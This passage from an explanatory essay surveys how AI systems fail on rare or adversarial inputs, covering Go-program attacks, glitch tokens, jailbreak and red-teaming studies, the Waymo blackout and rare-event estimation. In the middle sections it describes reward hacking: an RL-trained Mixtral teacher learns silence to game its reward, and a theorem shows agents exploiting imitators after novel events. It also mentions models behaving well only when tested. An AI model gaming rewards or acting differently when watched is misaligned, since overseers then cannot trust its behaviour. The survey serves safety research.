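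People can easily avoid all of these mistakes. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if nobody could pick a moment at which an ordinarily skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better. Every program they tested fails this standard, since an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. The standard is a useful way to require sensible behaviour on any input an opponent can supply, because people can already meet it.

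*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two networks against the original attacker, one convolutional and one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%. But the attacker had trained against KataGo, and nobody retrained it to beat the mixed network. KataGo's own defences had also looked strong before attackers were retrained against them.

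The KataGo project began using transformer networks in its main training run in August 2026, and describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. There appears to be no published test of them against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that switching to transformers alone will not remove the flaw, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

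Safeguards on language models have a similar record. Published defences that looked strong on fixed tests have mostly failed against opponents who adapted to them.

### Words that a model has hardly seen

Glitch tokens are a purer example than rings in Go of behaviour that training hasn't shaped. A program called a tokenizer cuts a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns a list of numbers for each one. If a token hardly ever appears in the training text, training barely adjusts its numbers, and the model's response to it is close to arbitrary. Anyone who knows the right string can trigger that response by typing it.

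Such tokens can arise because tokenizers build their vocabularies by joining short pieces into longer ones. For example, "rastructure" is one of the steps towards "Infrastructure". Once the whole word has its own token, the fragment seldom appears alone, but it stays in the vocabulary.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described glitch tokens in a 2023 blog post named after one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers soon developed automatic ways to find more, including the method in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Li (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 examples from seven language models and three commercial ones.

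A newer count of glitch tokens is much higher, partly because it uses a broader definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models that anyone can download. It asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called the token a glitch if the model failed at any of these. Glitches made up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, from 6,240 tokens in a small Mistral model to 48,287 in a small Gemma model.

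Many of these failures are weak evidence of neglect in training, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. But tokens that failed only the counting test made up at most 30% of the glitches in any model, so at least 8% of every model's vocabulary failed at repeating or spelling. The failures also affect ordinary tasks. In a sample from five of the models, 70.7% of glitch tokens caused an error in answering a question about a name, copying text or completing code. One model mistook "fortawesome", an icon library, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly when a space was added in the middle of the word.

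Larger models have fewer glitches, but still a great many:

| Model | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 15,878 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4, small version (E4B) | 48,287 | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 36,045 | 13.8% |

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence for those models comes from online posts and a user's bug report, and is much weaker than their own counts.

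Glitch tokens are easy to find because someone with access to the model can try every token. The largest vocabulary in the study has 262,144 entries, so picking one out takes only 18 bits of selection.

Tang and colleagues tried to fix glitch tokens in two models by deleting the rules that create them, so that the models received the tokens' shorter pieces instead. This fixed 37% and 41% of the glitches but broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, leaving both models with more glitches than before. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also broke up "Infrastructure". The researchers then searched for the best replacement for each glitch token separately and substituted it only where that token occurred. This fixed 85% of the glitches on average and left every normal token unchanged, so it is sometimes possible to fix how a neural network handles a rare input without affecting how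 it handles ordinary ones. This method requires a list of the bad inputs, which is possible for a vocabulary but not for Go positions.

### Larger models

If capability protected agents from opponents, attacks should succeed less often as models grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a simple curve to image models of many sizes:

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log10(number of parameters)

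The curve predicts a success rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion, with a further fall of 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, the curve averages over random changes, shapes or objects covering part of the picture, and standard collections of degraded or stylised images. None of these involves an opponent searching for the particular model's weak points, so the curve is better evidence about unusual images than about attacks.

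Whether larger language models resist attacks better depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs against three versions of the model Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest was much better protected than the smallest against an attack that needs a lot of computing, but almost no better protected against one that needs little. Because an opponent can choose the method, the model's safety depends on the working attack that needs the least computing.

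*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing adversarial training needs, including the search for adversarial examples, to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% while keeping accuracy on ordinary inputs within two percentage points of where it began. The amount grows roughly as the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, so a model ten times as large needs about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much computing for defence. Its initial training usually needs at least ten times as much computing as the smaller model's, so defence becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow.

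That is the most encouraging of these curves, but it describes defence against one attack of a fixed strength. No model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack instead.

### Longer reasoning

Like KataGo with search, a language model that reasons before it answers uses extra computation on each input. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of the tasks and attacks, the models became more robust as they used more computation to answer, although the experimenters had not trained them against those attacks or warned them. Their ordinary performance improved too. By contrast, according to the paper, larger models and longer training had brought little or no robustness on their own.

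*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, as long as attackers could not see the reasoning. If attackers can see the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. Hiding the steps only partly solves the problem, because some attacks can extract them and models that use tools may remain vulnerable.

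The benefit also depends on how far an input lies from the training data. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies models that answer questions about images. Extra computing hardly helped a model with only light adversarial training until the experimenters limited the attack to smaller changes, at most 16/255 of a colour value's range. Under that limit, even models with no adversarial training benefited. This fits the evidence from Go. Longer reasoning relies on what the model has already learned, so it can correct a careless answer more easily than it can make up for knowledge the model never learned.

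These studies used models that were small or early by the standards of late 2026, so the direction of their results is more useful than the exact figures. It is unclear how far the trends extend to today's largest models.

### Whether attackers keep up

One reading of this evidence is that capability and defence together steadily increase the compute an attack needs. For example, after nine rounds of training, a Go program that had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits lost only 4% at that setting to a new attacker. Larger language models are better at resisting attacks that use a lot of compute, and reasoning often helps. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much compute to be practical.

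The other reading is that attackers improve about as fast as the agents they target. KataGo's total training nearly doubled between the 2022 and May 2024 versions, from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days. The attackers that could beat those versions were trained for about 2,200 and 3,700 GPU-days, around a tenth of KataGo's total each time. Between May 2023 and May 2024, KataGo received another 15,600 GPU-days of training, nearly all of it ordinary self-play, but the May 2023 attacker needed only about 290 more GPU-days to beat the new version.

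The second reading fits Go better so far. Christiano hoped for improvements that multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input, but two years of progress in KataGo did not even double the effort needed to attack it. In language models, more reasoning time appears to add some robustness, while size alone adds little against low-effort attacks. Neither set of evidence supports relying on general capability to remove the weakness.

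The results from Go may not generalise far. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and methods that train against a varied population of opponents may be more robust than self-play. The attackers could also query a frozen target as often as they liked. An operator who notices repeated losses can change the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

Part of the difficulty is also temporary if the number of flaws is limited. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

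Attacking a program can prove that it is weak but not that it is strong. Tseng and colleagues define one form of robustness as the least computing needed to train a successful attacker, and attacks can only set an upper limit on that figure. During their nine rounds, three of the attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, yet the attacker from the final round beat all of those defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply. The researchers think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

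Opponents also search only where they choose to, and they stop once something works. KataGo's developer expects any one attacker to find one or two kinds of ring, more or less by chance, and to miss many others. To get more variety, Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings. One found the trick with the two gifted stones, but another ended up building rings anyway. These results therefore do not show how many flaws KataGo has or how often it would encounter one by accident.

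## Improbable inputs that arrive without an opponent

Even if every supplier is honest, somebody will eventually send the invoice agent the fatal string by chance, given enough invoices, and the estimate of one in a billion may be wrong. An agent that searches for high scores can also bring about situations its designers thought it would almost never meet.

### Many chances for a rare failure

If an agent fails with probability ε each time someone uses it, it gets through one use safely with probability 1 − ε. When the uses are independent, it gets through all N of them with probability (1 − ε)^N, so

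P(at least one failure in N uses) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

For small ε, (1 − ε)^N is almost exactly e^(−Nε). If each use of the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and people use it a billion times, Nε is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but the chance of none is 37% and the chance of two or more is 26%.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
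|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 95% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected loss per use doesn't change with volume, but a single repair covers every user, so it can pay for itself after 20 million invoices, or one year of use by twenty companies like the first. If even one failure would be intolerable, as with Christiano's catastrophes, the designer should consider the 63% chance of at least one failure rather than the average loss.

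People use language models often enough for rare failures to matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of queries in the billions per day. A model that received two billion queries a day and failed on one in a billion would fail at least once on about 86% of days. Dorman and colleagues add that undesirable answers are often common in a newly trained model, and that further training and safeguards make them improbable rather than impossible.

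Angell and colleagues tested how often such answers occur. They gave five small models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model first answered every request once, always taking the most likely next word. It then answered each request 10,000 times, picking words at random according to their probabilities. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

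| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Ten thousand people may each ask the same question once, even though one person is unlikely to ask it 10,000 times. Here the requests are ordinary and the rare event is the model's random choice of words, but the same arithmetic applies, including to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests when each was sampled 10,000 times, so its mistakes could account for some of the increase.

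The wording of a request can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get round any safeguards. When they asked Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, which asked how to "belittle" someone based on their gender, it was about one in 670. A tester who tried only the first wording would have underestimated the risk from the second by a factor of 300 million.

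### Failures that share a cause

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but many rare inputs arrive together because something has changed for everyone. The invoice company expects 0.001 fatal strings a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an update to a popular accounting program puts the string on 1,000 invoices. The expected number is then about 10 a year, ten thousand times the original estimate. Most of those invoices would be genuine, so the company would lose far less than $10 million on each. But the estimate of ε would still be badly wrong, and several years of past invoices would probably not reveal the error.

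A power cut in San Francisco caused a real failure of this kind among Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

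According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a response, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

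Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve them after the rest. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights successfully that day.

The local transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. It reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold.

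A dark traffic light is not a near-impossible observation. Nor is it arbitrary for a car to stop and ask for help when it encounters one, since a careful designer would choose that fallback for a single car. The trouble came from hundreds of cars relying on it during the same few hours. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

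### How independence hides the risk

A small team can support a large fleet if the cars need help at unrelated times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Those figures are from two months after the power cut, but they give an idea of the ratio.

To see how the assumption can mislead, suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight cars need help at any moment, and the chance that 30 or more do is roughly one in 300 million. A manager who relied on this calculation would consider 30 assistants more than enough.

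Now suppose that a large power cut happens once in ten years and lasts ten hours, and that at any moment during it a tenth of the cars need help. The 30 assistants then have 83 requests to handle at the same time. Such a power cut is under way about one hour in 9,000, so the team is overloaded more than 30,000 times as often as the first calculation implies.

Experience can mislead in the same way. By the time of the outage, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, passing through a huge number of ordinary junctions but far fewer power cuts. Even if a fleet had come through five outages without trouble, a failure rate of 45% per outage would still be compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level. Large outages may also differ from the small ones in the record, as they did here.

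Waymo's repair addresses the shared cause. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. One message to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate questions because cars that receive this information no longer need to ask about each light, as a Waymo manager explained at a city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

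But other events can affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic on 4 July 2026 after a fireworks display, which drew a crowd that was predictable to the day, and that some cars ran out of power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service in the city again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. These accounts do not establish that the remote assistants were overloaded again, but a fix for blackouts would not have helped with crowds or floods.

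The power cut also complicates the advice that an agent should ask a person when it sees something strange. The earlier calculations for the invoice agent used a cost of $5 per question, which is accurate only while somebody is free to answer. If one cause makes thousands of invoices look strange at once, each question also delays every other invoice in the queue.

### An agent that searches for reward

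An agent can also cause its own rare inputs. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, so the behaviour that earns the most may be bad. A common precaution is to reward the agent but penalise it for moving away from a base policy, typically a model trained to imitate people. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that defines Bayesian surprise:

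KL = sum over actions of P(action, agent) × log [P(action, agent) / P(action, base policy)]

If the base policy takes an action with probability p, an agent that always takes that action has a divergence of log(1/p) from the base policy. The divergence is about 20 bits for an action the base policy takes once in a million times. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite and no finite budget allows it.

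*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard can fail when the base policy only imitates the people whom the designers trust. Training pushes the imitator to give a reasonable probability to whatever those people do, but does not force it to give zero probability to what they never do. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button and the imitator, though a very accurate model of the operator, presses it one time in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator.

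The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow and revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. It favours simple rules, halving a rule's prior probability for each extra bit in the program that describes it. Let E be an event that has never happened. Every rule that fits the human data has a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then collects as much reward as possible. Past observations cannot distinguish the two, because both have made the same predictions so far.

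The second rule needs a somewhat longer program, so the imitator gives it less weight, but only by a fixed factor. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator must leave the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of the original rules. An agent can adopt that behaviour after E and incur a total divergence of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any target reward v below the best achievable,

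Δ = d + length(reward rule) + length(E) + length(v × P(history))

where each length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the item, and P(history) is the imitator's probability for everything so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans and is the same for every event. Since v can vary slightly, it may be possible to choose a value that makes the last term short.

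Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits. The imitator on its own might behave this way with a probability as low as 10^−301, so nobody would ever see it happen. But over a million actions, 1,000 bits averages only a thousandth of a bit per action, so a designer who watched the average would notice almost nothing.

The ε × L bound also concerns policies that are identical until E, but here the agent seeks reward, so it can wait for a new event and then amplify whichever of the imitator's improbable responses earns the most. The agent itself does the selecting, as the thief did in the earlier example.

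More human data barely helps, because the bound depends on how much data the imitator has seen only in that new events become harder to describe as the simple ones get used up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

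Changing the measure of distance may make matters worse. If designers limit the total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability without taking logarithms, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely. This is true even when the base policy is the trusted policy.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which was close to the state of the art among purely predictive models at the time. Two copies of Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy.

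The experimenters gave the teacher a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. A budget of 20 nats is enough to guarantee a behaviour that the base model has a one in 485 million chance of producing, which is nearly as rare as the fatal invoice string.

The teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long exchange of silences brings a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it in the first few turns to establish this pattern, then kept the pattern going with almost no further use of the budget. It also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence but moved a good way towards it.

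Ten nats corresponds to a chance of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to student remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator was imitating. Nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data, so their estimate relies on judgement.

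In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per word was lower. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

### Whether current systems can fail this way

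The experiment did not reproduce the theorem, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, saying that both their base model and their reinforcement learning were too weak. The theorem's reward-seeking policy is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The result supports the claim that an agent can easily amplify an imitator's simple, unlikely behaviours. The experiment did not test whether an agent would find a complicated plan to seize control of its reward, and the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than catastrophic.

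The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy exists within a small divergence, not that ordinary training would find one. The idealised imitator also needs unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how closely a neural network resembles it. Better models and more thorough training would remove the experiment's first weakness, but they would not settle that question.

Practice has also changed since 2024, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks in which fixed rules check the answer, because it slows training and may not improve the results. Models trained without it have even less to stop them from drifting into behaviour that was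 improbable under the base model.

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which steers training away from answers whose reward would fall sharply after a small change. In one example, a language model that grades mathematics gives high marks to wrong answers in a particular format. Their method prevented this and did better than a KL penalty across a range of tests. Their theory covers only rewards that fall sharply in this way, so an agent could still settle on a broad class of answers that the grader consistently overrates.

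Penalising an agent for straying from a policy blocks unusual good behaviour along with unusual bad behaviour, even when designers know that the policy is safe. In tests with ten random starting points and two measures of divergence, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that often no strength of penalty both stopped the agent from exploiting its reward and let it improve as much as it could have.

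### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator, which comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models remain, and they disagree about whether a teacher would ever stay silent:

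| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 100% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Stay silent | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 95%, and it asks a person for help in the remaining 5% of cases. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, so it never does anything the person would never do. Designers can make the set large enough that the true model is as likely as they want to stay in it.

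A larger set leads to more disagreement and therefore more requests for help. The theory guarantees that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the agent cannot keep asking at a constant rate forever. But the rate can fall very slowly. If the probability of asking at step t were t^−0.34, the agent would still be asking about 1% of the time after a million steps.

Nobody can build this imitator as defined, because it would have to consider every computable rule. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. But where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on such a group unless there were a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

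*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a workable method in a similar spirit. The method draws an answer from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it declines to answer. The designer chooses a number s, and the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. With R = 10 and two models that each have a one-in-a-billion risk, setting s to 2 keeps the combined risk to at most one in 100 million, whatever a third model does.

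The guarantee is weak if the models share a flaw, and Kalai and colleagues note that some attacks work on many language models at once. Safe models may also assign high probability to very different answers, and the method will then often decline to answer. Like the cautious imitator, it then needs a person or some other fallback. A new situation can make every copy of an agent unsure at the same time, so their requests for help may arrive together, as they did in San Francisco.

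## What it takes to check and limit behaviour on rare inputs

The invoice company can repair its agent for $200,000 because somebody has found the fatal string. Usually nobody knows whether such a string exists. A designer who wants sensible behaviour on rare inputs must then either find out how the agent responds to them or make it stop when it receives one. Both options take resources, and people who call the behaviour harmless often add that they take too many.

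### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails on each test input with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). A tester who sees no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

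By the statistical rule of three, if the agent processes ten thousand invoices without a failure, the company can conclude that it fails on at most about three in ten thousand. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the company would need three billion invoices without a failure, which is 3,000 years of its business. The agent could process that many in five weeks at 1,000 a second, but someone would have to make up the invoices, and the limit would then apply to made-up invoices instead of real ones.

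Good agents can also easily fail the test. An agent that fails once in a billion inputs has only a 5% chance of handling three billion without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must fail less than once in 58 billion inputs. A single failure during the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The limit holds only for inputs that arrive the way the test inputs did, so it does not cover inputs that an opponent picks.

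### Searching for failures and training on them

Adversarial training replaces random tests with repeated rounds of searching for failures and training on them. The attacker may be a person or a program. For image classifiers the goal is usually to

choose the policy that minimises the average, over training inputs, of (the worst loss that a permitted change can cause)

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), was an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way with language models. One model continued stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors, some using a search tool, tried to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss. Training the classifier on their successes roughly doubled the time they needed to find another, from 20 to 44 minutes without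 the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text.

If every further round doubled the time again, this would be the kind of improvement Christiano wanted, but one comparison is not enough to show that. Half an hour of work would also not deter a thief. The tool cancelled most of the gain. Contractors who had it needed only 26 minutes against the trained classifier, compared with 20 minutes for contractors without it against the untrained one.

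Later experience is mixed. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against others, as happened with Go programs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a more encouraging result with filters trained on artificially generated examples of permitted and forbidden requests. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found one method that made an early version of the guarded model answer most of the forbidden questions in full detail. A later version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing per answer.

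The Alignment Research Center worries about models that behave well only when they suspect a test. It also points out that users may come across inputs the attackers never considered, and that outsiders may search with more resources than the designer had. The Center proposes thinking of the attackers as a process that produces inputs, each with some chance of success. Suppose that chance is one in a million. A team that makes 10,000 attempts will find nothing 99% of the time and report that the system is safe. Outsiders who make ten million attempts by the same method can expect ten successes.

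The designer would therefore like to estimate the one-in-a-million failure rate, even though the team never saw a failure. The estimate would also partly answer the objection to random testing, because it would cover inputs from people who are trying to cause harm.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling is the standard way to measure a rare event without waiting for it. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of input x, then

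P(failure) = average, over inputs drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise]

Suppose invoice references are nine random digits, and a tester suspects that the agent mishandles the ten references in which all the digits are the same. The tester draws half of the test invoices from those ten and the rest at random. If the agent fails only on 777777777, that reference has a real probability of 10^-9 but appears in about one test invoice in 20, so each failure gets a weight of 10^-9 / 0.05, or 2 × 10^-8. In 1,000 test invoices the tester sees about 50 failures and correctly estimates the real probability of failure as 50 × 2 × 10^-8 / 1,000, or 10^-9.

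If the fatal string is 482915067 instead, the tester would need about two billion invoices to see it, so the estimate after 1,000 is almost certainly zero. Importance sampling is correct on average whichever inputs the tester samples more often, but if those inputs rarely include the fatal string, nearly every estimate will be too low.

Wu and Hilton compared four methods of estimating the probability of a rare output, two based on importance sampling and two on the model's internal state. They used three very small language models, of one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. The rare output was a particular token that the model chose as the most likely next one. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs, and picked events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method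 then had to estimate these probabilities using only 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model.

To find inputs that favour the chosen token, both importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing the input would affect the output. The method that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for interactions between tokens did better on the larger models.

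The better of the two internal methods splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. From 65,536 runs it gets about 4.3 billion (65,536²) artificial states and counts how many would produce the token. This method did worse than importance sampling but clearly better than the other internal method, which fitted a bell curve and barely beat guessing the same number for every event.

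The internal methods can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it, an advantage that the scores do not reflect. Importance sampling has to find such an input, so it fails whenever the search does. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that applies SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, to its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. The estimate is about one in 10^77, because SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs.

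How to score an estimate is itself in dispute. Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, which suits a tester who fears false reassurance. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't have those answers.

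They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. The method that recombines internal states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. They also tried a method that works in stages, each time keeping the internal states that come closest to producing the token and making variations of them. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1^9, or 10^-9. This method was less biased, and it did best or roughly tied when errors in both directions counted equally. The method that recombines internal states did best when underestimates counted much more than overestimates.

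Neither method is accurate enough to certify a system. The spread of errors from one token to another ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, and 3.1 orders is a factor of more than 1,000. The methods may also count some internal states that don't correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

### Rare answers to ordinary requests

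A filter could easily block a single forbidden token, but people worry about whole answers or sequences of actions, which can vary even when the input stays the same. To test for these, testers use importance sampling on the answers. They build a version of the model that misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which pushes it towards complying with harmful requests. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. They checked the results against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, so they could not independently check their much smaller estimates, including the five in a trillion for Phi-4.

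They also used the estimates to predict the risk from requests they had not tested. For n new requests of the same kind,

P(at least one has a risk above t) = 1 − (share of requests with a risk of at most t)^n

When they applied this to 7,725 reworded requests, estimates from 30% of them were good predictors of the worst risks among the other 70%. The formula assumes that new requests resemble the tested ones, which might be true for ordinary users but won't necessarily be true for an attacker.

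The most accurate results for very rare events come from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty that stops the model from producing the event in only a few of the ways it can happen. They tested 319 events, with probabilities as low as 10^-9, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In most cases the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the answer, which they chose because its true probability is relatively easy to calculate.

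After training, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within about a factor of 15 of the true probability, for GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. Plain sampling would need about 10^11 answers to measure a probability of 10^-9 to within 10%. The table shows how many samples each approach needs, for ten-token answers, to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. The last column includes the computing used in training.

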